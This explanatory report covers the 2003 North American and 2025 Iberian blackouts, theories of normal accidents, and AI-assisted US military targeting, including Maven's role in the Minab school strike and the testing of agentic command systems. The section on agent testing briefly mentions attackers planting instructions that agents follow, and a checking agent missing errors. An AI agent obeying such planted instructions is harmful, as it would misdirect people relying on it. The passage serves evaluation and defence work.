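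FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event shortly after 14:14, and new data piled up behind that event. At 14:41 the server failed, and its programs, including the stalled one, moved to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later, much as the backup for British flight plans did in 2023. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working. The system had no alarm for its own failure, and the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy.

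Over the next hour, three of the main lines supplying Cleveland and Akron touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. All three were within their emergency ratings.

| Time | Line lost | Load as a share of emergency rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | about 120% | Relay reacted to an overload as if it were a short circuit |

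Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. From 15:39, smaller lines also began to overheat, sag and fail.

FirstEnergy's instruments were still sending accurate data to AEP, MISO and PJM, so several people outside the control room could see parts of the problem, and they telephoned. AEP called at 14:32 and 15:19 to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and saw no problem. A tree-trimming crew reported a fault they had witnessed but named the wrong line, which the operator's screen showed was carrying power. The Perry nuclear plant called three times, and at 15:46 its operator warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer." FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared these clues with one another, and they had no wall map to combine them on.

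MISO's screens showed that breakers had opened but did not link them to a line, so MISO did not learn until that evening that Harding–Chamberlin had failed. AEP noticed the overload on Star–South Canton at 15:35 and asked PJM to cut 350 MW of electricity trades. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but the line failed about six minutes after the request. Investigators later found that the cut would barely have helped, because the line was mainly supplying local demand.

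The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of customer load in Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load and a fortieth of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost. Before 15:41, a cut of 500 to 1,000 MW would have been enough to keep the line in service.

Harding–Chamberlin was lost an hour before Sammis–Star, but operators had less than an hour to cut load, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and would have had to send staff to the switches. It also had no automatic system for cutting load when the voltage fell. An operator who deliberately blacks out part of a city can't easily prove afterwards that something worse would have happened. The Task Force therefore recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation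 when they cut load under approved guidelines. Its most important recommendation was to make the industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory, which Congress did in 2005.

### Seven minutes of cascade

The loss of the Sammis–Star line at 16:05:57 cut the last main route into northern Ohio from the south-east. For the next three minutes, the grid still stabilised after each failure. At 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, two more major lines disconnected, and power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit began to flow the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. At 16:10:36, lines across Michigan started to disconnect within seconds of one another. Ten seconds later, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. It had been importing power and could not generate enough of its own. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

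The relays worked as engineers had set them. Long-range backup settings disconnected Sammis–Star and 13 other important lines because of overloads. The Task Force thought these lines might otherwise have stayed in service for up to 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, which might have given people time to recognise the emergency and cut load. One smaller line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. But the extra time would have helped only if somebody had understood the problem, and FirstEnergy's operators had already missed it for most of an hour.

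The cascade stopped partly because disturbances weaken with distance, and partly because some areas that had separated from the failing grid could supply themselves. Most of New England kept its power, helped by automatic load cuts that reduced demand to match what its generators could produce.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: too much voltage

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the 2025 blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

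Voltage depends on *reactive power*, the energy that builds and maintains the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it, so the voltage around a line tends to rise when the line carries less power.

The voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning, and the grid had gone through episodes of *oscillation*, in which power swings back and forth between regions. When the voltage dipped during these episodes, operators disconnected some of their *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power. They damped the oscillations with measures that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed in advance. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the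 permitted range. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer disconnected, and the grid lost 355 MW of wind and solar power in Granada. It lost another 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in five provinces a second later. The three losses totalled about 2,000 MW, or 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW that Spain was using, according to the trade site Digital Substation. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were no longer synchronized with the rest of the European grid, and at 12:33:21 their alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

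That is 24 seconds after the Granada loss. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* says the grids collapsed in under 90 seconds, probably counting from smaller losses that began at about 12:32. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and organised a response in either period.

### Why each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest

A plant disconnects at high voltage to protect its equipment from damage. But many of the Spanish plants were helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded and supplied more of it. Both effects raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

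Protection settings can determine whether a fault disconnects one plant or several. As an invented example, suppose the voltage is 433 kV and each plant that disconnects raises it by 1 kV. Four plants have protection set to disconnect them at 434, 435, 436 and 437 kV. A fifth plant disconnects because of an unrelated fault, and the voltage rises to 434 kV. The plant set to 434 kV then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 435 kV, and so on until all five have disconnected. If all four settings had been 440 kV, the voltage would have stopped at 434 kV and the grid would have lost only the fifth plant.

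Spain had little room for such a rise. Its upper limit for normal operation was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Spanish generators were already allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Many generators could therefore disconnect once the voltage was at most 5 kV, or about 1 per cent, above the normal limit. The panel also found that many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so some plants may have disconnected too early.

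Other plants were connected but did little to control the voltage. Spain's renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between their active power and their reactive power. A plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 10 units if it cuts its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising. Conventional plants had to help control the voltage, but some did not follow the required values closely enough and faced no financial penalty for this.

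The automatic defence plans then cut off customers, as they are meant to do when generation is lost, but a response designed for one kind of cascade can fail against another. Cutting off customers would have relieved the overloaded lines in Ohio, but in Spain it could not correct the high voltage and probably raised it further, because cutting demand leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

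Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, although the government and some experts rejected the idea that these had left the grid vulnerable. All the generation in the three large losses was wind or solar, and the way these plants handled reactive power contributed to the blackout, but the operating rules required them to handle it that way. The panel found several interacting causes, including the performance of conventional plants, and according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the technology needed for its recommendations is already available. The evidence supports changing how renewable plants control voltage more than it supports having fewer of them.

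### Are such accidents normal?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows quickly from another, with little slack in between. Small failures happen in every system, but in one with both properties, a few will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone can work out why. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

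Perrow also thought that the obvious remedies conflict. When failures combine unexpectedly, people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed responses under central control. Backups and safety devices add more parts that can interact. He classed power grids as tightly coupled but less complex than nuclear plants.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow with fieldwork. They studied organisations that ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres, aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity company, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and could report mistakes without being punished. In quiet periods decisions followed the chain of command, but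 when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem decided, whatever their rank. If an organisation can switch between these two ways of making decisions, Perrow's dilemma is less severe than he thought.

A system can also avoid accidents through luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental detonation. He found many near-accidents, some involving the safety measures themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

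The hour before the Ohio cascade fits the Berkeley researchers' view. Better tree-cutting, emergency training and communication between computer staff and operators would each have made the cascade less likely, and none of them required new technology. The Spanish blackout is closer to what Perrow described, since a successful measure against oscillations helped create the conditions for a different failure. The panel could still identify practical remedies afterwards. Perrow could reply that such remedies don't address the next combination of failures, but this makes his theory hard to test, because a long period without an accident is also compatible with it.

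Training helps before a cascade, but during the seconds when people can't intervene, the outcome depends on settings that engineers chose months or years earlier. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept full automation for stopping electrical cascades because people are too slow, provided that the design ensures safety. They would require human approval for restoring service, where a mistake could do great harm and there is more time. Restoring Spain's grid, for example, took almost 16 hours.

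### What interconnection gains

Joining grids lets utilities share spare generation. Suppose ten separate utilities each have a largest generator of 1,000 MW. Each needs 1,000 MW in reserve to survive its loss, so together they need 10,000 MW. If they join their grids, 1,000 MW of reserve covers the loss of any one generator, and 2,000 MW covers two at once, as long as the lines have room to carry the power to where people need it.

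Losing a single plant has little effect on a large grid. The area that blacked out in 2003 accounted for about a tenth of the load on North America's eastern grid, so the total load was roughly 600,000 MW. Losing a 1,000 MW plant there removes about a sixth of 1 per cent of the supply. FirstEnergy was importing 21 per cent of its electricity on the afternoon of the blackout, when several of its plants were out of service. Those imports kept homes supplied on a hot day, but they also put more load on the lines into Cleveland. After the 2025 blackout, connections with France and Morocco helped restore supply, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025).

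Blackouts on this scale are rare. ENTSO-E describes the 2025 blackout as Europe's most severe in more than 20 years. A customer who loses power for 16 hours once in 20 years is without it for an average of 48 minutes a year, or about 0.01 per cent of the time. This average understates the harm, because everybody loses power at once, along with the services that depend on it. Even a local outage can disrupt other automated networks. In December 2025, an outage in San Francisco disrupted robotaxis.

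Engineers can limit how far a disturbance spreads by joining regions with direct-current links, which do not require the two sides to stay synchronized. Québec has such links with its neighbours and kept almost all its power in the 2003 blackout. But these links do not provide instant support when a generator fails, so each side must rely more on its own reserves in the first seconds.

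## AI in military command networks: Maven, the US Army's new network and the 2026 war with Iran

The staff who choose targets for an air campaign may work from records that are several years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Planners had prepared the target list with the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets and weapons. Nobody has shown that Maven's AI mistook the school for a base, but officials say that some staff trusted the system to catch errors of this kind.

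### Linking every sensor to every weapon

The idea behind such networks predates their use of AI. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued in a US Naval Institute magazine for *network-centric warfare*, in which armed forces organise themselves around their network instead of around individual ships and aircraft. They expected units that shared the same picture of the battle to coordinate with fewer orders from above and to act before the enemy could respond. They borrowed the computer industry's rule that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its members. That rule is based on the number of possible connections and does not account for the quality of the information they carry.

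The Pentagon's current version of the idea is *Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (CJADC2). "Joint" refers to all the US services and "combined" to their allies. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. CJADC2 aims to let any sensor pass a target to the best-placed weapon, whichever services own them. The Army's IBCS and the Navy's CEC already do this for air defence, where the target is a moving object on a radar. CJADC2 also covers targets such as buildings and supply depots, which people have to identify from photographs, intercepted signals and old reports.

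### How Maven produces a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video, because analysts could not watch it all. Palantir, an American data company, now makes the much larger Maven Smart System.

The first step is detection. Engineers train a model on images in which people have marked objects such as missile launchers. The model searches new images, draws a box around each likely object, and gives it a label and a confidence score. An operator who accepts low scores will find more of the real launchers but will also mistake more lorries for launchers.

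Maven puts detections on a map with other reports. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That figure does not measure how many sources confirm a particular target, because several inputs may repeat one database entry and others may not cover the site.

Staff can turn a detection into a *target nomination*, a proposal to attack that describes the location, what is there and why it matters. Other nominations start from an existing intelligence record. The staff then rank the nominations and match them with weapons. If a launcher will probably drive away within 20 minutes, an aircraft that needs 30 minutes to arrive would probably be too late, so the software should suggest a rocket battery that can hit the launcher in five. That suggestion depends on the accuracy of the 20-minute estimate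 and of the list of batteries that are ready to fire. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons.

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally reviewed a target before a crew attacks it. Maven is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. A commander still has to approve the attack, but by then the software may have influenced which of several thousand sites the commander is considering. The commander will also probably see a summary of the site without the photographs and reports behind it.

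### Faster work, and who measured it

The figures on time saved come almost entirely from the armed forces. Staff used to take hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with Maven, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the software's benefits, but they were describing a change in working practice and had not run a controlled test.

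The chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, said that a tool in Maven summarises the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four to five people for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays this claim from the trade site DefenseScoop and notes that it has not been independently verified. The official's team had to deliver its tools within 24 hours, and he said that about half of the 33 it had built early in the war were still in use.

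Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports. Replacing those systems removes many of the gaps between them, but it also makes more people depend on the same software and records.

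The number of targets is harder to interpret. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Maven helped prepare the target list, but the rate of attack also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and the count does not show how many targets were correct.

Independent evidence on the results is scarce and less favourable. The monitoring group Airwars examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that harm increased when the military introduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, but the finding is evidence against the assumption that better data processing alone will protect civilians. Timed experiments that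 give human and machine planners the same problem provide better evidence on speed and quality. However, they cannot show whether a headquarters will use the hours it saves to check targets or to attack more of them.

### One data layer for an Army division

The Army is building its own system, *Next Generation Command and Control* (NGC2), to give its divisions a shared picture of the battlefield. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a single interface to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. They handle tasks such as radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drone operations and tracking units.

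The applications all draw on what the Army calls a *data layer*. If every program keeps its own data, the artillery's program can show a friendly company in one place while the logistics program shows it in another. Connecting 40 programs directly could require a separate translator for each of 780 pairs, but with a common layer each program needs only one connection. A registry lists the available data and services, and conversion software puts incoming data into common formats. The layer has to run in distant data centres and on computers in the field, where a unit may lose its link and have to work from a local copy of the data that is going out of date.

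The Army first tried two versions of its new network. In July 2025 it gave a prototype contract to a team led by the defence company Anduril, which supplied the 4th Infantry Division with everything from applications to communications equipment (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). A team led by Lockheed Martin worked only on the data layer, for the 25th Infantry Division (U.S. Army, *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*). In June 2026, after exercises with both divisions, the Army settled on a common data baseline with Anduril in charge. It uses Anduril's Lattice software, Palantir's Foundry and registries from Raft (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026).

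### A security memo and the Army's reply

On 5 September 2025, less than two months after the Anduril award, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo about the prototype's security. He found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. He advised the Army to treat the prototype as a "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect. Reuters quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

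Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’ as Companies Say Flaws* lists the prototype's main faults. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of users' activity, and several third-party applications had serious vulnerabilities. Each fault made the others worse. An intruder who got in through a weak application and took over one account could have read everything in the shared layer, and investigators would have had no log of what the intruder did. If each program had kept its own data, the same break-in might have exposed only one program's records.

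Anduril replied that the memo reflected an outdated state of the system, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said his staff and the developer had triaged and mitigated the problems (Collins, 2025). He said most had taken days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work. These claims are plausible, since engineers can add access rules and logging to a prototype fairly quickly, but they come from the people who run or sell the system.

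The later accounts of NGC2's progress also come from the Army. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes exercises with the two divisions in which soldiers tried to stress the hardware and software under realistic conditions, and the Army has declared NGC2 "ready to scale". In August 2026, Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and had determined which vendors could take part. That claim is hard to reconcile with a prototype that kept no record of what its users did. Published results from an independent team that had tried to break into the system would be more convincing than the exercises or the assurances.

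### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. The school operated openly, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

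On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News reporters interviewed survivors and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials have put the toll as high as 180.

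The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to reporters. They described a series of missed opportunities that began years before the war.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database planners use for targeting, so the main database kept the old label. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data. When such data is old, intelligence officers are expected to check the site against images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. That check either did not take place or did not work.

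The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a photograph from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. The staff's images may have been older than reported or too poor to show the changes, or nobody may have examined them closely.

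The site was entered into Maven with its old label, alongside other potential targets, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise the list.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had set them up after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and their work included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, and the one at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in the planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory.

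If a basic check for civilians takes roughly half an hour per target, a list of 1,000 targets needs about 500 hours of work. Ten people working 12 hours a day would finish in just over four days, while one person would need almost six weeks. Maven had shortened the preparation of the list to minutes, but each check took as long as before, and the cuts had left fewer people to do them. Even if only one record in 1,000 was dangerously out of date, a list of that length would contain one such record on average.

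The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A reviewer who saw only the main database would have found it listed as a military facility, but one who saw a recent commercial image would probably have noticed the playground. Unlike the crew of a Patriot battery, who had a minute or less, the military had about seven years to connect the analyst's note with the target record.

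### What part did AI play?

The available evidence is limited, but according to the officials, the school passed through Maven and was included in its recommendations, and some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Those staff expected Maven to flag outdated information and contradictions, although it is unclear why. This is a form of automation bias, in which people trusted software to run checks it may never have been designed to run.

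The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* makes the broader claim that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Iran's representative later told the UN Security Council that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify targets and provide coordinates. He cited published reports, so his statement adds no independent evidence. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that, contrary to the first reports, a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. Even if a language model helped rank the list, nobody has published evidence that it labeled the school as military, and according to the officials, that label came from the old database.

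According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had fed stale data into Maven. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Old records can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said that the planners had the wrong location for their intended target, and that the databases used to check it did not show the embassy at its current address.

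Human error and AI error are hard to separate at Minab. People let the record go out of date and approved the target. Maven helped them prepare far more targets in the same time, and its presence seems to have led some of them to believe that someone or something else was checking. According to the report in the Los Angeles Times, Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This suggests that software could have helped in February, although the feature would have needed access to the analyst's note or a recent image.

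In another case, an AI system's output appears to have misled people more directly. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after the system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* gives this as an example of the danger of combining secret intelligence with public data, which an enemy can also falsify.

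### The Pentagon's account and its critics

The government has said little. President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, then said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside CENTCOM would investigate, and said the United States never targets civilians. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes a journalist who questioned Iran's casualty figures and suggested that the Guards had used the school as a shield. Being next to a base put the school at greater risk, but it does not explain why the building itself was on the target list.

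By September, officials said the report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. After the elections, the Pentagon had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an article from The Atlantic.

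The critics mainly argue that planners have a duty to verify a target, whatever software they use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission went further in September, concluding that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. On the narrower point of precautions, the critics have the better case, because commercially available images contained evidence of a school and the planners knew the date of the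 attack in advance.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 says commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It does not set one level for every weapon or require a person to approve each shot.

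The directive defines a weapon as *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend a site or a vehicle against sudden attacks. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

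On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still gave the 2023 text as the current requirement.

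The strike on Minab could have formally met that requirement. People selected the site and approved the attack, and the Tomahawks flew to the location they were given. The directive deals mainly with what a weapon does after activation, but the mistake was in the information people used before then. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Targeting software would then face the same kind of review, but officials would have to decide what else counts, since maps, databases and transport schedules also contribute to an attack.

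At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask less about how autonomous a system is and more about how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. His questions seem more useful than asking about autonomy for a system like Maven, which can contribute to a wrong decision even when a person makes it.

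### Language-model agents in command

The next systems will do more of the staff's work. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced *Agent Network*, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement promised rigorous testing and oversight. The US Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with higher command, according to a US Government Accountability Office report cited in Вести.ru's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*. Such units need the help most, but they also have the fewest people to check the agents' work.

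*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a Brazilian military institute, is one of the more detailed published designs. It describes an orchestrator that divides an officer's request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. One agent might combine radar and signals reports while another suggests a response. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect a weapon, and the recommendation must include the evidence behind it.

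Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, but they propose sensible measurements for one. Besides speed, testers would record how often people override a recommendation, how long they take to approve it, and how often an attacker can plant instructions that the agents follow. If people override only one recommendation in 100, the agents may be very good or the people may have stopped checking. Testers could tell the difference by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong.

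### Why tests of single components miss faults

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that good test results for a model or a single agent are weak evidence about how the deployed system will perform. The deployed system also contains other agents, data sources and human operators, and some faults exist only in the connections between them.

Suppose one agent summarises intelligence records, a second nominates targets, and a third looks for signs of civilians. The first agent labels each record with the date it was last edited, but the third treats this as the date of the latest photograph. If somebody corrected a spelling mistake in a record last week, the third agent will process a seven-year-old photograph as new. Both agents can pass their own tests, because the first reports edit dates correctly and the third handles photograph dates correctly.

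A check can also miss errors because it relies on the same incomplete information as the agent it checks. Suppose the second agent makes 20 wrong nominations in every 1,000, and the third catches 90 per cent of wrong nominations when testers give it the full records. A designer would expect two wrong nominations to get through. In service, however, the third agent reads only the first agent's summaries. If half the wrong nominations come from facts missing from those summaries, the third agent cannot catch those ten, and it will miss one of the other ten, so eleven get through.

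There was a similar gap between people and software in the Minab case. Palantir did not consider it its job to find flaws in the intelligence, while some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to find them. Testers could have confirmed that the database returned records and Maven displayed them correctly without discovering that nobody was responsible for checking whether the records were still accurate.

Testing the whole system is the obvious remedy, but it is harder with agents than it was for the Navy when it connected real combat systems in its laboratories. The Navy's systems ran fixed software against a scripted air battle, whereas agents can choose their own sources and tools, keep memories from earlier tasks and hand work to new agents that were not in the test. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 representative trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about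 1 per cent. That still allows for nearly ten mistakes in a list of 1,000 targets, and the result applies only while the system and its tasks remain similar to those in the trials.

Richard and colleagues therefore recommend narrower claims that testers can support. A developer might show that the agents work for a defined type of mission, measure how much their answers vary between identical runs, and add hard limits that the agents cannot override. Commanders would also set a date or condition after which the test evidence expires and must be renewed. The paper does not assess how well people can supervise such agents, although military policy relies on that safeguard most. Testers could examine it by including a school that the main database still lists as a barracks, storing the correction in a separate system, and counting how often a person or an agent removes the school from the target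 list.

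## Experiments on people and machines making battle decisions

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments in Las Vegas in which military crews plan air battles with and without AI tools. The tools have made planning much faster, and in one experiment the best of them also made fewer mistakes than the crews. Other researchers have used surveys to study how readily people follow a machine's advice when they shouldn't. None of the published results shows whether a crew would notice that its software had failed, or could take over from it halfway through a battle.

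### The Air Force's two-week sprints

The experiments are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend two weeks writing software for a small part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and matches units to targets. Battle managers try the tools in a simulated battle and tell the programmers what to change. The Air Force designs the battles and scores the results itself.

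The first DASH, in April 2025, addressed which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. Four companies and one Air Force team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers, who worked through one battle without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision time fell to a seventh, that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, and that their errors were comparable to people's.

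The average is more informative than the best tool's result. But the announcement gives no times in minutes or error rates, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the figures came from an "initial analysis". The crews also used the tools only on their second run, so part of the gain may have come from practice. The experiment would have separated the two effects if half the crews had started with the tools.

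In July 2025 six companies and one military team worked on choosing the best available weapon for a target. The published figures for speed differ widely. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the speed gain was sixteen-fold. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. At those rates the software took about 0.8 seconds per plan and people took 320, so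 the software was about 400 times as fast. The figures may describe different tools or parts of the task, but the accounts don't explain the difference.

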